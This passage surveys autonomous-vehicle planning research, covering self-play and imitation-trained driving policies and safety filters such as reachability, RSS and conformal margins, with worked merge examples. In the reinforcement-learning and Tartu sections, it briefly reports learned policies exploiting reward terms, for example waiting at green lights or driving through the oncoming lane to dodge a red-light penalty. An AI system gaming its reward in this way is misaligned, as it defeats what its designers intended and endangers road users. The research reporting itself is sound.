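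*ExecDiffuser* (October 2026) describes a planner that generates the AV's motion with a diffusion model. The planner scores 38.35 on interPlan, 55 per cent higher than an earlier diffusion planner but below PDM-Closed, which scores 41.9.

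## Driving policies trained by imitation and self-play

The planners described so far forecast what other drivers will do and then choose a plan. A driving policy is a network that does both in one step. It takes in the lanes, the route, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and outputs the AV's next steering and acceleration. It has no output for q, the chance that the human keeps going when the AV enters. But if the AV enters in front of some cars and waits for others, the policy's training must have built in some assumption about how drivers respond. An engineer can change that assumption only by changing the training.

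### Copying recorded drivers

Imitation trains the network to maximise the probability it gives to the recorded action in each recorded situation. In the merge, the network learns to enter when people do, and so picks up their judgement of q. This works only if the network can observe what those people were judging by. In the earlier example of 1,000 encounters, drivers merged 475 times, nearly always when the other driver had left room. A network that cannot detect the room learns to merge 47.5 per cent of the time whether there is room or not. Its overall rate matches the drivers', but the other driver refuses to yield in 95 of its merges instead of 10.

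Imitation also weakens once the network's own actions change the scene. The recordings contain only situations that human drivers got into, so if the AV drifts half a metre off course, it reaches a position that is rare in them. Its next action is then less reliable, and it may drift further. More data helps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* tested the next-token model SMART in scenes where the other vehicles replayed their recordings. SMART caused a collision in 25 per cent of scenes after training on 10 minutes of human driving, and in 1.6 per cent after training on 52 days. When the 52-day model drove every vehicle, its overall collision rate rose from 4.4 to 6.1 per cent.

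### Reinforcement learning in simulated traffic

In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator, receives a reward and adjusts its actions to earn more, so it trains on the situations that its own driving creates. Earlier rewards for driving added up many terms, such as keeping the right speed and position, and policies exploited them. One learned to wait at green lights, because it collected a steady reward for standing still at red ones. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced these terms with a single goal:

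reward per step = percentage of the route completed in that step × penalty factors − T

The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and cover lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive and subtracts a further T = 1, so most of the loss is the points the AV would have earned on the rest of the route. Suppose the AV has 50 points of route left, and waiting for a later gap would lose it 2 of them because time runs out. Its expected score is 50(1 − q) − q if it enters and 48 if it waits, so it should enter when q is below 3.9 per cent, almost the same threshold as in the merge. With only 5 points left, the threshold rises to 33 per cent, because a crash then loses far fewer points.

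The simple reward let the team train on 500 million samples in nuPlan with one eight-GPU computer. The policy scored 90.6 on the validation set with reactive traffic. This was 7.9 points above Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation, but below the rule-based PDM-Closed, which scored 92.1.

A policy trained this way learns q from the traffic in its simulator. Among IDM cars, which always brake for a car in their lane, it can learn to enter every time. Replayed cars never brake for it, so it learns to keep out of their way. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, policies trained among replayed cars caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of the policy drove the other cars.

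### The GIGAFLOW training loop

Self-play makes copies of the policy the other drivers, so the traffic improves as the policy does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used it at Apple to train a policy without any human driving data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, repeats the following steps in 38,400 simulated worlds at once:

1. The simulator places up to 150 road users at random on one of eight synthetic maps and gives each a destination.
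2. Each road user draws a vehicle type and its own set of reward weights.
3. One network chooses every road user's action from what that road user can observe, which includes the positions and speeds of its neighbours but not their destinations or reward weights.
4. The simulator moves everyone and gives each road user its own reward.
5. The training algorithm compares each result with what a second network expected, and makes the actions that did better than expected more probable. It skips up to 80 per cent of the samples, those that went about as expected.
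6. Every road user switches to the updated network.

The reward function favours reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying centred in the lane, and penalises running red lights or stop signs and accelerating harshly. Because the weights vary between simulated drivers, some are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Since no driver can observe another's weights, the policy must allow for all these styles.

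The engineer's choice of weights therefore determines q. Suppose the main-lane driver in the merge loses 2 points by braking, and the simulator draws that driver's crash penalty uniformly between 0 and 100. Drivers with a penalty below 2 keep going, so q is 2 per cent and an AV with the usual payoffs learns to enter. If the simulator instead draws the penalty between 0 and 40, q is 5 per cent and the AV learns to wait. Neither range is based on measurements of people.

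A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one eight-GPU computer. The resulting policy scored 93.8 on nuPlan's validation set. It had 15 collisions in the 1,118 scenes, and the team traced all of them to faulty starting positions, sensor noise, pedestrians who did not react or other vehicles running red lights. In GIGAFLOW itself, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. The other vehicles there were copies of the policy with the same habits, so this figure does not measure how well it would drive among people.

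### TerraZero and varied traffic

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, warn that a policy trained only against copies of itself can settle into degenerate patterns. Wu and colleagues keep GIGAFLOW's random reward weights and add road users that the policy does not control. Some follow the IDM in a cautious, normal or assertive mode and may change mode during a scene, while others use a planner like PDM-Closed. The simulator also adds parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks and jaywalkers. The maps come from real cities, but the road users start at random places and training uses no recorded driving. The simulator hides the destination for 30 per cent of the cars, so the policy learns to drive sensibly without one.

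The policy was trained on 16 GPUs and has about 3.5 million parameters, compared with GIGAFLOW's six million. The same version produced both scores reported earlier, 94.2 on the validation set and 70.9 on interPlan. A plain self-play policy from another study scored 42.1 on interPlan. Wu and colleagues credit their improvement to practice on scenes like those in the test. Familiar traffic may also have helped, because the IDM drives the other cars in both benchmarks. On a larger set of 335 interPlan scenes, the policy lost the most marks for slow progress, scoring 67.1 on progress and 95.5 on avoiding at-fault collisions.

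### Conventions that people do not share

Copies of a policy can settle on either of the merge's two pure equilibria, merging cars first or main-lane cars first, because each copy does best by following the convention that the others follow. The reward slightly favours merging cars going first, though people are less likely to follow that convention. A driver who is equally often in each position loses 1 point on average if merging cars go first and 2 points if main-lane cars do. An AV trained under the merging-first convention enters every time, even if far more than 4 per cent of human drivers would refuse to yield.

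Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, observed such a convention. They trained a GIGAFLOW-style policy on a map of Tartu in Estonia, then sent pairs of cars towards 63 junctions and roundabouts where the side road had a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way to the other. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene. The policy had no reward for yielding at the lines, and it had learned to avoid collisions without learning who has priority.

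The same policy also exploited a gap in the red-light penalty, which applied only to cars that crossed the stop line in their own lane. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined, it avoided the line by driving through the oncoming lane. Some of these failures may be due to the smaller scale, since the researchers' models had a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's, and the one in the junction test trained on 57 years of simulated experience instead of 9,500.

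Longer training does not necessarily help self-play policies drive among other kinds of drivers. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained self-play policies for 100 billion steps. The policy with a simple reward hardly ever caused a collision among copies of itself. Among IDM cars, its collision rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve with training. On 1,000 highly interactive scenes, such policies scored 59.5 out of 100 among copies, 45.1 among IDM cars and 37.1 among replayed human drivers. Part of the drop from copies to IDM cars arises because the self-play traffic was easier for every planner. PDM-Closed, which had no part in the training, also scored higher in self-play traffic (29.2) than among IDM cars (24.1).

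Training with varied partners reduces this overfitting, but only for the kinds of variety the engineer includes. In the Tartu study, drivers with different penalties for leaving the road behaved alike once the penalty was above a quarter of its maximum, so much of the randomisation produced no variety. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists separate dynamics, rewards and goals, because GIGAFLOW models them all with the same equations of motion. *DriveZero* (2026), however, found no consistent advantage from self-play. Its policy performed about as well when it controlled only the AV in mixed traffic as when it also controlled up to ten other cars.

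Local habits are harder to include, because a map gives the direction of each lane but not how readily local drivers make room. A TerraZero policy trained only on American maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy by self-play on the new city's maps.

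### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Another remedy is to penalise the policy for driving in ways that people rarely do. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *SPACER*, add a term to the reward that depends on how probable each action is under a model of human driving:

reward = task reward + α × log(probability of the action under the human model)

They also penalise the overall difference between the policy's action probabilities and the model's. The model, a version of SMART, takes the whole scene as input, while the policy takes only what is near its own car.

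Suppose the human model gives a merging driver a 3 per cent chance of entering and a 97 per cent chance of waiting. The extra term is then −3.5α for entering and −0.03α for waiting. Under the merging-first convention, an AV that enters loses only 3.5α, while one that waits loses 4 points plus 0.03α. Waiting is better for the AV once α exceeds about 1.15, and the convention then breaks down. With a smaller α, the AV keeps the convention but earns less.

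*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* anchors a self-play policy to a small network trained to imitate human drivers on as little as 30 minutes of driving. Among replayed human traffic, the anchored policy caused collisions in 0.7 per cent of scenes, against 2.1 per cent for plain self-play. With a 3-hour anchor in the same traffic, collisions were also milder, and the share with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. Plain self-play policies rushed to their destinations in 3.8 seconds on average, while anchored ones took 6.4. The realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more.

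The anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the 200 most difficult interactive scenes. The recorded drivers could not react in any of these tests, so the results show that the policies adapt to people's driving, but not that people would yield when the policies rely on them to.

The table compares methods on Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic, for vehicles only. The distance is the average gap between a simulated vehicle and its recorded path, in the closest of 32 attempts.

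| Method | Realism | Distance from recorded path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.710 | 12.7 m | 3.8% |
| Self-play anchored to a small imitation policy | 0.716 | 12.3 m | 4.4% |
| Self-play anchored to SMART (Chang and colleagues) | 0.741 | 4.1 m | 3.6% |
| TerraZero, without human data | 0.740 | 6.1 m | 0.6% |
| SMART with extra training, imitation only | 0.766 | 1.5 m | 6% |

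Anchoring to SMART clearly improved on plain self-play, but TerraZero reached almost the same realism with varied traffic and random weights alone. The realism score averages over many features of motion, so it does not show whether either policy gives way in the same situations as people.

Anchored policies could also serve as driver models inside a planner. The policy by Chang and colleagues has about 65,000 parameters and simulates 212 scenes a second on one GPU, while the SMART models simulate 22.5. Most of INTERACT's planning time goes to SMART's forecasts, so a faster driver model could let it sample several reactions to each plan instead of one.

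### Cameras and company research

Self-play policies receive exact positions and speeds, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, first train a policy by self-play over 2.4 billion simulated kilometres. They then freeze the part that chooses actions and train a vision network on 1.83 million camera images, each paired with a description of the scene, until the frozen part chooses much the same actions from the images as from the descriptions. They use no recorded human actions as targets. In a photorealistic simulator, the camera-based policy matched or beat earlier systems that learned from human driving. But the frozen part keeps whatever driving conventions the self-play produced. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned by self-play also carries over to real-world observations after light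 adaptation of the perception system.

Companies that develop AVs have begun to describe such training publicly. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the driverless-truck developer PlusAI, presents driving as a negotiation in which the most dangerous situations are so rare that a person can drive for years without meeting a particular one. Self-play can produce them on demand. TerraZero and TerraTransfer come from Applied Intuition, which supplies software for AVs. Wu and colleagues leave tests on physical vehicles to future work.

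### Reading a policy's internal forecasts

A policy that does not output forecasts may still form them internally. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such forecasts with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. Each probe had to predict which of 64 squares around the AV another vehicle would occupy 1 to 4 seconds later. The team probed an imitation policy, a reinforcement-learning policy and SMART.

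With more training data, the imitation and reinforcement-learning policies became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but not at singling out the nearby ones that were about to come closer. Before collisions, the probe's signal for the area around the AV became strong only in the last second. Braking at 8 m/s² for one second shortens the distance travelled by 4 metres. The pattern was similar for both policies, although there were far fewer collisions to examine for the reinforcement-learning policy.

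This analysis covered only drives that ended in a collision, so it does not show how often the policies notice a dangerous vehicle in time. Some of those vehicles may also have become dangerous only at the last moment. Each square is 12.5 metres wide, which is too coarse to reveal q. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² for 2 seconds falls only 4 metres behind one who keeps going, so both may well end up in the same square.

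Jeon and colleagues also tested whether the policies use their internal forecasts. They altered a network's representation of one vehicle so that it forecast a different future position, then used another probe to read where the AV planned to go. The AV's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. In most cases they had moved the other vehicle's forecast into the AV's path. Only 34 cases corrected a wrong forecast, and these often restored a sensible plan. The changes were in the plans that the probe read, so they do not show how many collisions better forecasts would prevent.

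## Safeguards against a wrong driver model

Engineers add safeguards to limit the harm when the driver model is wrong. The AV can measure while driving how well the model fits the person ahead, rule out actions that would make a crash unavoidable if the human responded in the worst way, keep a distance set by a formal rule, or keep an escape route available until the human's intention is clear. Each safeguard still relies on an assumption about people and slows the AV down in some situations.

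### Estimating online how far to trust the model

In the noisy-rational formula, beta sets how reliably a person picks the best option. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses beta to measure how well the model fits the person. When someone repeatedly acts in ways the model gives low probability, the planner lowers its estimate of beta, and the forecast spreads over more possible actions. The person may still be behaving sensibly. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill looks irrational under a model that doesn't include the spill.

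The planner assigns a probability to each of a short list of beta values and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each observation. Suppose that in the merge it assigns 80 per cent to a beta of 0.05 and 20 per cent to a beta of 0.02. The human then accelerates, which has a likelihood of 0.05 under the higher beta and 0.4 under the lower one.

| | Before | After the human accelerates |
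|---|---|---|
| Belief in beta = 0.05 | 80% | 33% |
| Belief in beta = 0.02 | 20% | 67% |
| Chance the human keeps going (q) | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| AV's decision (threshold 4%) | Enter | Yield |

A planner with beta fixed at 0.05 would keep q at 0.7 per cent and enter in both cases. But the list of beta values limits how much the update can help. With 0.02 as the lowest value, q cannot rise above 12.3 per cent, however the driver behaves. Even a beta of zero gives only 50 per cent, while a driver determined not to yield keeps going every time. The planner can infer from a low beta that its model fits badly, but not what the driver will do instead.

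Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values of beta were enough. They also let the belief drift back towards equal probabilities between observations, so old evidence counts for less. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. When people detoured around a spill that the robot did not know about, the adaptive planner kept further away from them than planners with a fixed high or fixed low beta, and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three planners kept similar distances, but the adaptive one reached its goal several seconds sooner. When the model was complete, adapting beta did not worsen the results.

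The planner rejected any path with a collision probability above 1 per cent, but it used only the probability at the path's riskiest moment. A path with a 1 per cent risk at each of ten independent moments would pass, although its total risk would be nearly 10 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this method is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

Their model also assumes that the human does not react to the robot. This is reasonable for a small drone in a building, but in the merge it brings back the problem of predict-then-plan. A wide forecast of a driver who ignores the AV soon covers the whole gap. BIBeR, by Distelzweig and colleagues, has a confidence term that applies a similar check to a forecast that includes the human's reactions.

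The computation used to be slow, and earlier demonstrations had slow robots and at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaced the calculation over every possible position with many sampled futures that a graphics processor handles in parallel. The method was 300 times faster than an equivalent one on an ordinary processor, and it updates forecasts 125 times a second. A robot using it moved safely among several people, but they were on foot, and the model again leaves out their reactions to the robot. One of the paper's two planners penalises a position only when the probability of a collision there reaches 10 per cent, which would be far too lenient for a merge.

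### Reachability filters

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability doesn't use probabilities. It finds every state from which the worst human action would force a collision, however well the AV reacts, and a filter then keeps the AV out of those states. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, compute a value V for each combination of the two cars' relative position, heading and speeds:

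V(state) = the smallest separation that results if the AV does all it can to increase it and the human does all they can to reduce it

States where V is zero or less are unsafe. While V is well above zero, the AV follows its planner. When V gets close to zero, the filter allows only those AV actions for which V would not fall even under the worst human action:

minimum over human actions of [∇V · f(state, AV action, human action)] ≥ 0

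Here f describes how the state changes, and ∇V is the slope of V. Among the actions that pass, the AV takes the one closest to its plan.

The calculation works backwards from collisions and assumes that the AV will react to the human, which makes it less cautious than forecasting everything the human could do. Suppose the AV follows a human driver at 25 m/s, the human drives at 22 m/s, and both cars can brake at 8 m/s². If the human brakes fully, their car stops after 30 metres. An AV that commits to holding its speed for the next 3 seconds will travel 75 metres, so it needs a gap of 45 metres. If the AV instead brakes as soon as the human does, a gap of 9 metres is enough.

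The worst-case human always keeps going, which is the same as setting q to 1. With the fixed payoffs, the filter would therefore never let the AV enter the lane. On a real road, it lets the AV move towards the lane as long as braking or steering back would still avoid a crash.

Leung and colleagues tested the filter on a full-size research car at about 8 m/s, comparing three controllers. The car started beside a virtual car that a person drove with a joystick, and the two had to swap lanes within a short distance. The person sometimes swerved blindly towards the AV.

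| Controller | Response when the human swerved in | Safety by V | Smoothness (g-forces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Kept following the plan | Lowest, and varied widely | High |
| Filter that stays close to the plan | Braked and swerved only as far as needed | Almost as high as switching | Almost as high as no filter |
| Switch to the best evasive action | Braked hard and swerved far out of the lane | Highest | Lowest |

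The measure of efficiency was the force on the car, so the results do not show how much time the filter costs.

V fell below zero in every experiment, even though the theory guarantees that it won't. Leung and colleagues traced this mainly to their model of the AV, which assumed that the steering angle could change instantly, while the real steering took about 2 seconds to move from one extreme to the other. V could drop from 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, meaning that the cars could end up overlapping by 30 centimetres in the worst case. A safety buffer above 0.5 might have left enough time, but it would have stopped the AV from swapping lanes with a cooperative driver.

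The same calculation was too cautious about the human. It assumed the human's car could change its turning rate instantly, so a human who merely drove slightly to one side of their own lane could make the AV swerve. A filter that considers only the other car can also create new dangers. In one simulation, the AV swerved completely off the road. Adding a road boundary to the planner's constraints prevented this.

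Adding the missing steering details would take much more computing time. The table of V had about 10 million entries for seven quantities and took 70 hours to compute. An eighth quantity with nine possible values would make the table nine times larger, and computing it at the same rate would take about 26 days. Each further car adds several quantities, so Leung and colleagues treated only one human driver at a time.

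Neural networks can approximate V without a table. *ConDR* (2026) trains networks to err towards rating states as unsafe, and uses them in filters for simulated aircraft and a drone with 13 state variables. From starting states that were verifiably safe, unfiltered aircraft collided with a pursuer in 14 to 22 per cent of runs. The new filters had the lowest collision rates of the methods compared, in some cases zero, without intervening more often. Sampling also avoids the table. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), a learned controller at an intersection without signals caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 of 100 test cases with three, four and five vehicles. There were no collisions with the filter, but it also intervened in cases that would have ended safely. Having no collisions in 100 cases is still consistent with a true collision rate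 of up to 3 per cent.

### Shrinking the unsafe set when the model fits

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combines reachability with an online estimate of beta. The driver model is a leader-follower game, and the AV keeps a belief over the human's role and beta. The AV ignores human trajectories with a probability below 0.1 per cent, finds the strongest braking, acceleration and steering in the rest, and looks up an unsafe set computed for those limits. The set shrinks while the human behaves as the game predicts, but if the human deviates, the belief moves towards a low beta, more trajectories remain, and the set grows back to the full worst case.

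In the merge, if beta is known to be 0.1, q is 0.006 per cent. This is below the cut-off of 0.1 per cent, so the AV could ignore the possibility that the human keeps going. If beta is 0.05, q is 0.7 per cent and the AV must guard against that possibility. The cut-off is much stricter than the merge's threshold of 4 per cent, and corresponds to a crash penalty of 4,000.

Tian and colleagues simulated 20 interactions for each kind of driver. The table shows how much of the time the filter overrode the planner.

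| Simulated driver | Roundabout: full set | Roundabout: adaptive set | Motorway: full set | Motorway: adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3% | 4.7% | 28.3% | 9.2% |
| Plays the game with errors | 29.8% | 7.3% | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| Distracted, ignores the AV | 42.1% | 41.7% | 64.8% | 62.3% |

None of these runs ended in a collision. The adaptive filter raised the AV's reward by about a quarter with drivers who played the game well and, as it should, gave almost no benefit with distracted drivers.

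The study also tested the method with parts removed. When the AV estimated the human's role but not beta, it collided with distracted drivers in 25 per cent of runs, because it relied on a game model that did not describe their behaviour. When it estimated beta but assumed, as Fisac and colleagues do, that people ignore the AV, it never collided but overrode the planner 24.7 per cent of the time, about as often as with the full set. Cooperative drivers did react to the AV, and the model could only treat their reactions as a poor fit.

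Tian and colleagues also computed the sets for 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. Fewer encounters counted as unsafe with the adaptive set than with the full set. But people sometimes drove into even the smallest set the method allows, which accounts only for the accelerations and turns that the other driver went on to make. Any filter of this kind would therefore interrupt some manoeuvres that human drivers complete safely.

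### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to guarantee that an AV never causes a crash. No AV can guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car in the middle of a busy motorway can't escape if the cars around it steer into it. The three work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They based RSS on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They wanted proof because testing is too slow. Showing through testing that an AV causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

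RSS has five rules: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever possible without causing another. For the rule about hitting a car from behind, the minimum following distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

or zero if this is negative. The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. During the response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b_r or harder. The front car brakes at b_f at most. The formula adds the distance the rear car covers before and during braking and subtracts the stopping distance of the front car.

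The table shows the result for two cars driving at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 3 m/s² during that time. The last column gives the traffic that one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept that distance.

| AV brakes at | Car ahead brakes at | Minimum distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 18 m | 4,000 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 62 m | 1,350 |
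| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 101 m | 850 |

The assumed braking rates therefore determine whether the AV follows at 0.7 seconds or at 2.5 seconds. Other drivers would often move into the longer gap, which is 62 metres, and the AV would have to fall back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the braking rates, because these rates define what any driver may reasonably assume about others.

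When the distance falls below the minimum, the AV must brake at b_r or harder, after its response time, until the distance is safe again. The proof that it will then never hit the car ahead goes step by step through time, since every dangerous period begins at a safe distance, from which the required braking is always enough to avoid a collision. The AV can make this calculation separately for each nearby car and obey the strictest result. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the proof by computer for driving along a lane, but not for sideways movement. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a way to break safety down into concrete conditions engineers can check.

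The proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than b_f. At a merge, RSS also relies on the driver behind the AV, because the formula for the minimum distance assumes that this driver will respond within ρ and brake at b_r. A driver looking at a phone does neither. Under RSS, that driver is to blame for a resulting crash, though the AV must still take any evasive action it can without causing another. Assigning blame does not determine the merge threshold, which depends on how often such drivers appear.

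The same formula rules out many merges that people make. In the cut-in that the IDM predicted wrongly, the AV entered 20 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 25 m/s and drove 3 m/s slower. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s² and the human responds in half a second, RSS requires a gap of 27 metres. With a more realistic response time of 1 second, it requires 45 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid such defensive driving. They reject a version of the duty of care under which an AV may change lane only if nobody else has to adjust, calling it useless because that AV would block traffic.

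*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous but avoidable test scenes, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and replaces them with distances based on the cars' physical limits. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) reports that one extension of RSS can make driving overly conservative and that other researchers have tried to reduce the distances. Some researchers also use RSS to block unsafe actions during reinforcement learning.

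### Contingency plans

A planner can also postpone the decision. In contingency planning, the AV prepares one plan for each intention the human might have, and all the plans begin with the same few seconds of driving:

cost = cost(shared part) + sum over intentions i of belief(i) × cost(plan for i)

The shared part of the plan must be safe whatever the human intends, while each later branch has to be safe only for the intention it assumes, so the vehicle can edge forward with a guaranteed way to back out.

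Suppose the AV drives at 20 m/s with 100 metres of ramp left, and can comfortably brake at 5 m/s². It needs 40 metres to stop, so it can travel 60 metres, or 3 seconds, before it must either commit to merging or start braking. The planner starts with a 10 per cent belief that the human will keep going, and the human slows by 1 m/s every half-second, as in the earlier example of belief updating. After six observations, or 3 seconds, the belief has fallen to about 0.5 per cent, and the AV can enter. At a crash penalty of 10,000, however, the belief must fall below 0.04 per cent. That takes 12 observations, or 6 seconds, so the AV has to start braking first.

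The plan therefore depends on how long the AV needs to identify the human's goal. In simulated driving, *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) found that an AV that guarded against every intention over the whole horizon was inefficient, while one that branched at a time chosen by rule of thumb had observed too little by then and collided. The study used reachability to compute the longest time the AV might need to identify the goal, and branching at that time was safe and efficient. The calculation assumes that the human follows the noisy-rational formula towards one of the listed goals. A driver who slows down to read a road sign can still mislead the planner, and the AV may then give up its escape option at the computed time because it has inferred the wrong goal.

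*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) also uses reachability, to compute how long the AV can postpone its decision while each branch remains physically possible. The planner takes several futures per vehicle from a learned predictor and merges those that leave the AV much the same corridor. This reduces the number of branches without dropping any predicted future, and in the paper's tests it also improved safety and comfort.

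A planner that postpones its decision still needs an assumption about how the human responds to the AV. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes passive plans, which take the other drivers' intentions as given, from active plans, in which those drivers respond to the AV. In the merge, a passive plan uses the same q whether the AV drifts towards the line or stays on the ramp. In *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control*, Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg (2023) build an active planner with a branch for each decision the human could make and a model from neuroscience of how the human decides. In simulation, their AV planned assertive manoeuvres that conveyed its intent. However, an active plan again depends on the driver model to estimate how people react.

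### Filters around learned planners and predictors

Many newer filters work with a neural network that proposes the plan or forecasts the traffic. A common difficulty is that a filter can make an unsafe plan safe without making it useful. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) shows this in 100 simulated parking scenarios with fixed obstacles. The learned policy proposes four routes with different weights, and in half of the scenarios a wall blocks the routes with the highest weights. In one of these, the car crashed without a filter, and it stopped in front of the wall with a filter that stayed close to the top-ranked route. With that filter, the car reached a parking space in none of the 50 blocked scenarios, even when the filter looked 2 seconds ahead.

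Jun and Joa instead look for a safe trajectory that is likely under the whole mixture of routes. When the preferred route is impossible, the filter can move to another without a separate switching rule. The filter succeeded in 99 of the 100 scenarios and never collided. The same approach might help an AV merge behind a car when it cannot merge ahead, but the study included no other drivers.

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, place a filter inside a diffusion planner. After each stage of noise removal, the filter corrects the trajectory and passes it back to the network. Its rule is a control barrier function, which limits how fast the AV may approach another vehicle. If h is the distance between the two cars minus a safety margin, then

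rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that grows with h. With α(h) = 0.5h, an AV with 6 metres to spare may close the gap at up to 3 m/s, and one with 2 metres to spare at up to 1 m/s. The filter changes only the speed and keeps the planned path, so the AV does not swerve into the next lane to avoid a crash.

Ku and Lyu tested the filter on nuPlan scenes in which the unfiltered planner had crashed. The collision rate fell from 100 per cent to 10.3 per cent, and the overall score also improved on the ordinary validation set and on Test14-hard. The starting rate was 100 per cent because the test used only crash scenes, so the improvement in everyday driving is much smaller. The filter also relies on predicted positions for the other cars. Its formula for how h changes includes only the AV's motion, so the proof treats a stopped AV as safe, even if it has stopped halfway into a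 lane with a car approaching.

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a learned forecast. Engineers record how far the forecasts were from what people did, and choose a margin that would have covered, say, 90 per cent of the cases. A new case will then fall within the margin with 90 per cent probability, provided it comes from the same distribution as the recordings. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, point out that the AV's own driving breaks this condition. With a smaller margin, it drives closer to people, who then behave differently from those recorded.

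Their remedy is to change the margin gradually and add an allowance for the change in plan. Let r be the present margin, m the margin that the latest observations would justify, and κ a bound on how strongly a change in margin changes people's motion. When m is smaller than r,

new margin = (m + κr) / (1 + κ)

If the present margin is 2 metres, the measured margin is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.2, the next margin is 1 metre. The trust region that Distelzweig and colleagues use in INTERACT follows similar reasoning.

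In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, the corrected margin settled at about 0.78 metres and kept its 90 per cent coverage. A fixed margin of about 0.54 metres, calibrated only once, let the car drive more efficiently, but almost no pedestrian's path stayed within it. Recalibrating without the allowance also brought coverage close to zero before it recovered. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) describes the same effect and reports that repeated recalibration raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods in simulations with two or three vehicles or robots.

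The correction requires that a small change in the AV's plan causes only a small change in what people do. This holds in the simulation, where the pedestrian moves away smoothly. But a driver at a merge may brake if the AV arrives half a second earlier and keep going if it arrives half a second later. The bound κ would then have to be very large, and the method guarantees a valid update only when κ is below 1. The method also needs an initial margin that is already safe, and on a busy ramp a margin that large may leave the AV no gap to enter.

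## How simulated traffic changes the measured safety of a planner

Most of the scores so far come from simulation, where a driver model moves the other cars. If the planner and the simulator share a wrong assumption about people, the test cannot reveal it. In the earlier merge example, 6 per cent of drivers keep going, so a planner that always enters does worse than one that waits. In simulated traffic where everyone brakes, entering loses nothing and waiting still loses 4 points, so the reckless planner scores higher.

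### Log replay, IDM traffic and learned traffic

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, report scores for the same recorded human driving in three kinds of traffic. On nuPlan's common validation set, it scores 94 when the other cars replay their recordings, 80 when IDM controls them and 76 when the learned model SMART does. The AV makes the same movements each time, so the traffic accounts for the whole difference. A replayed AV cannot brake when a simulated car does something the real one did not, so the lower scores are not evidence of bad driving.

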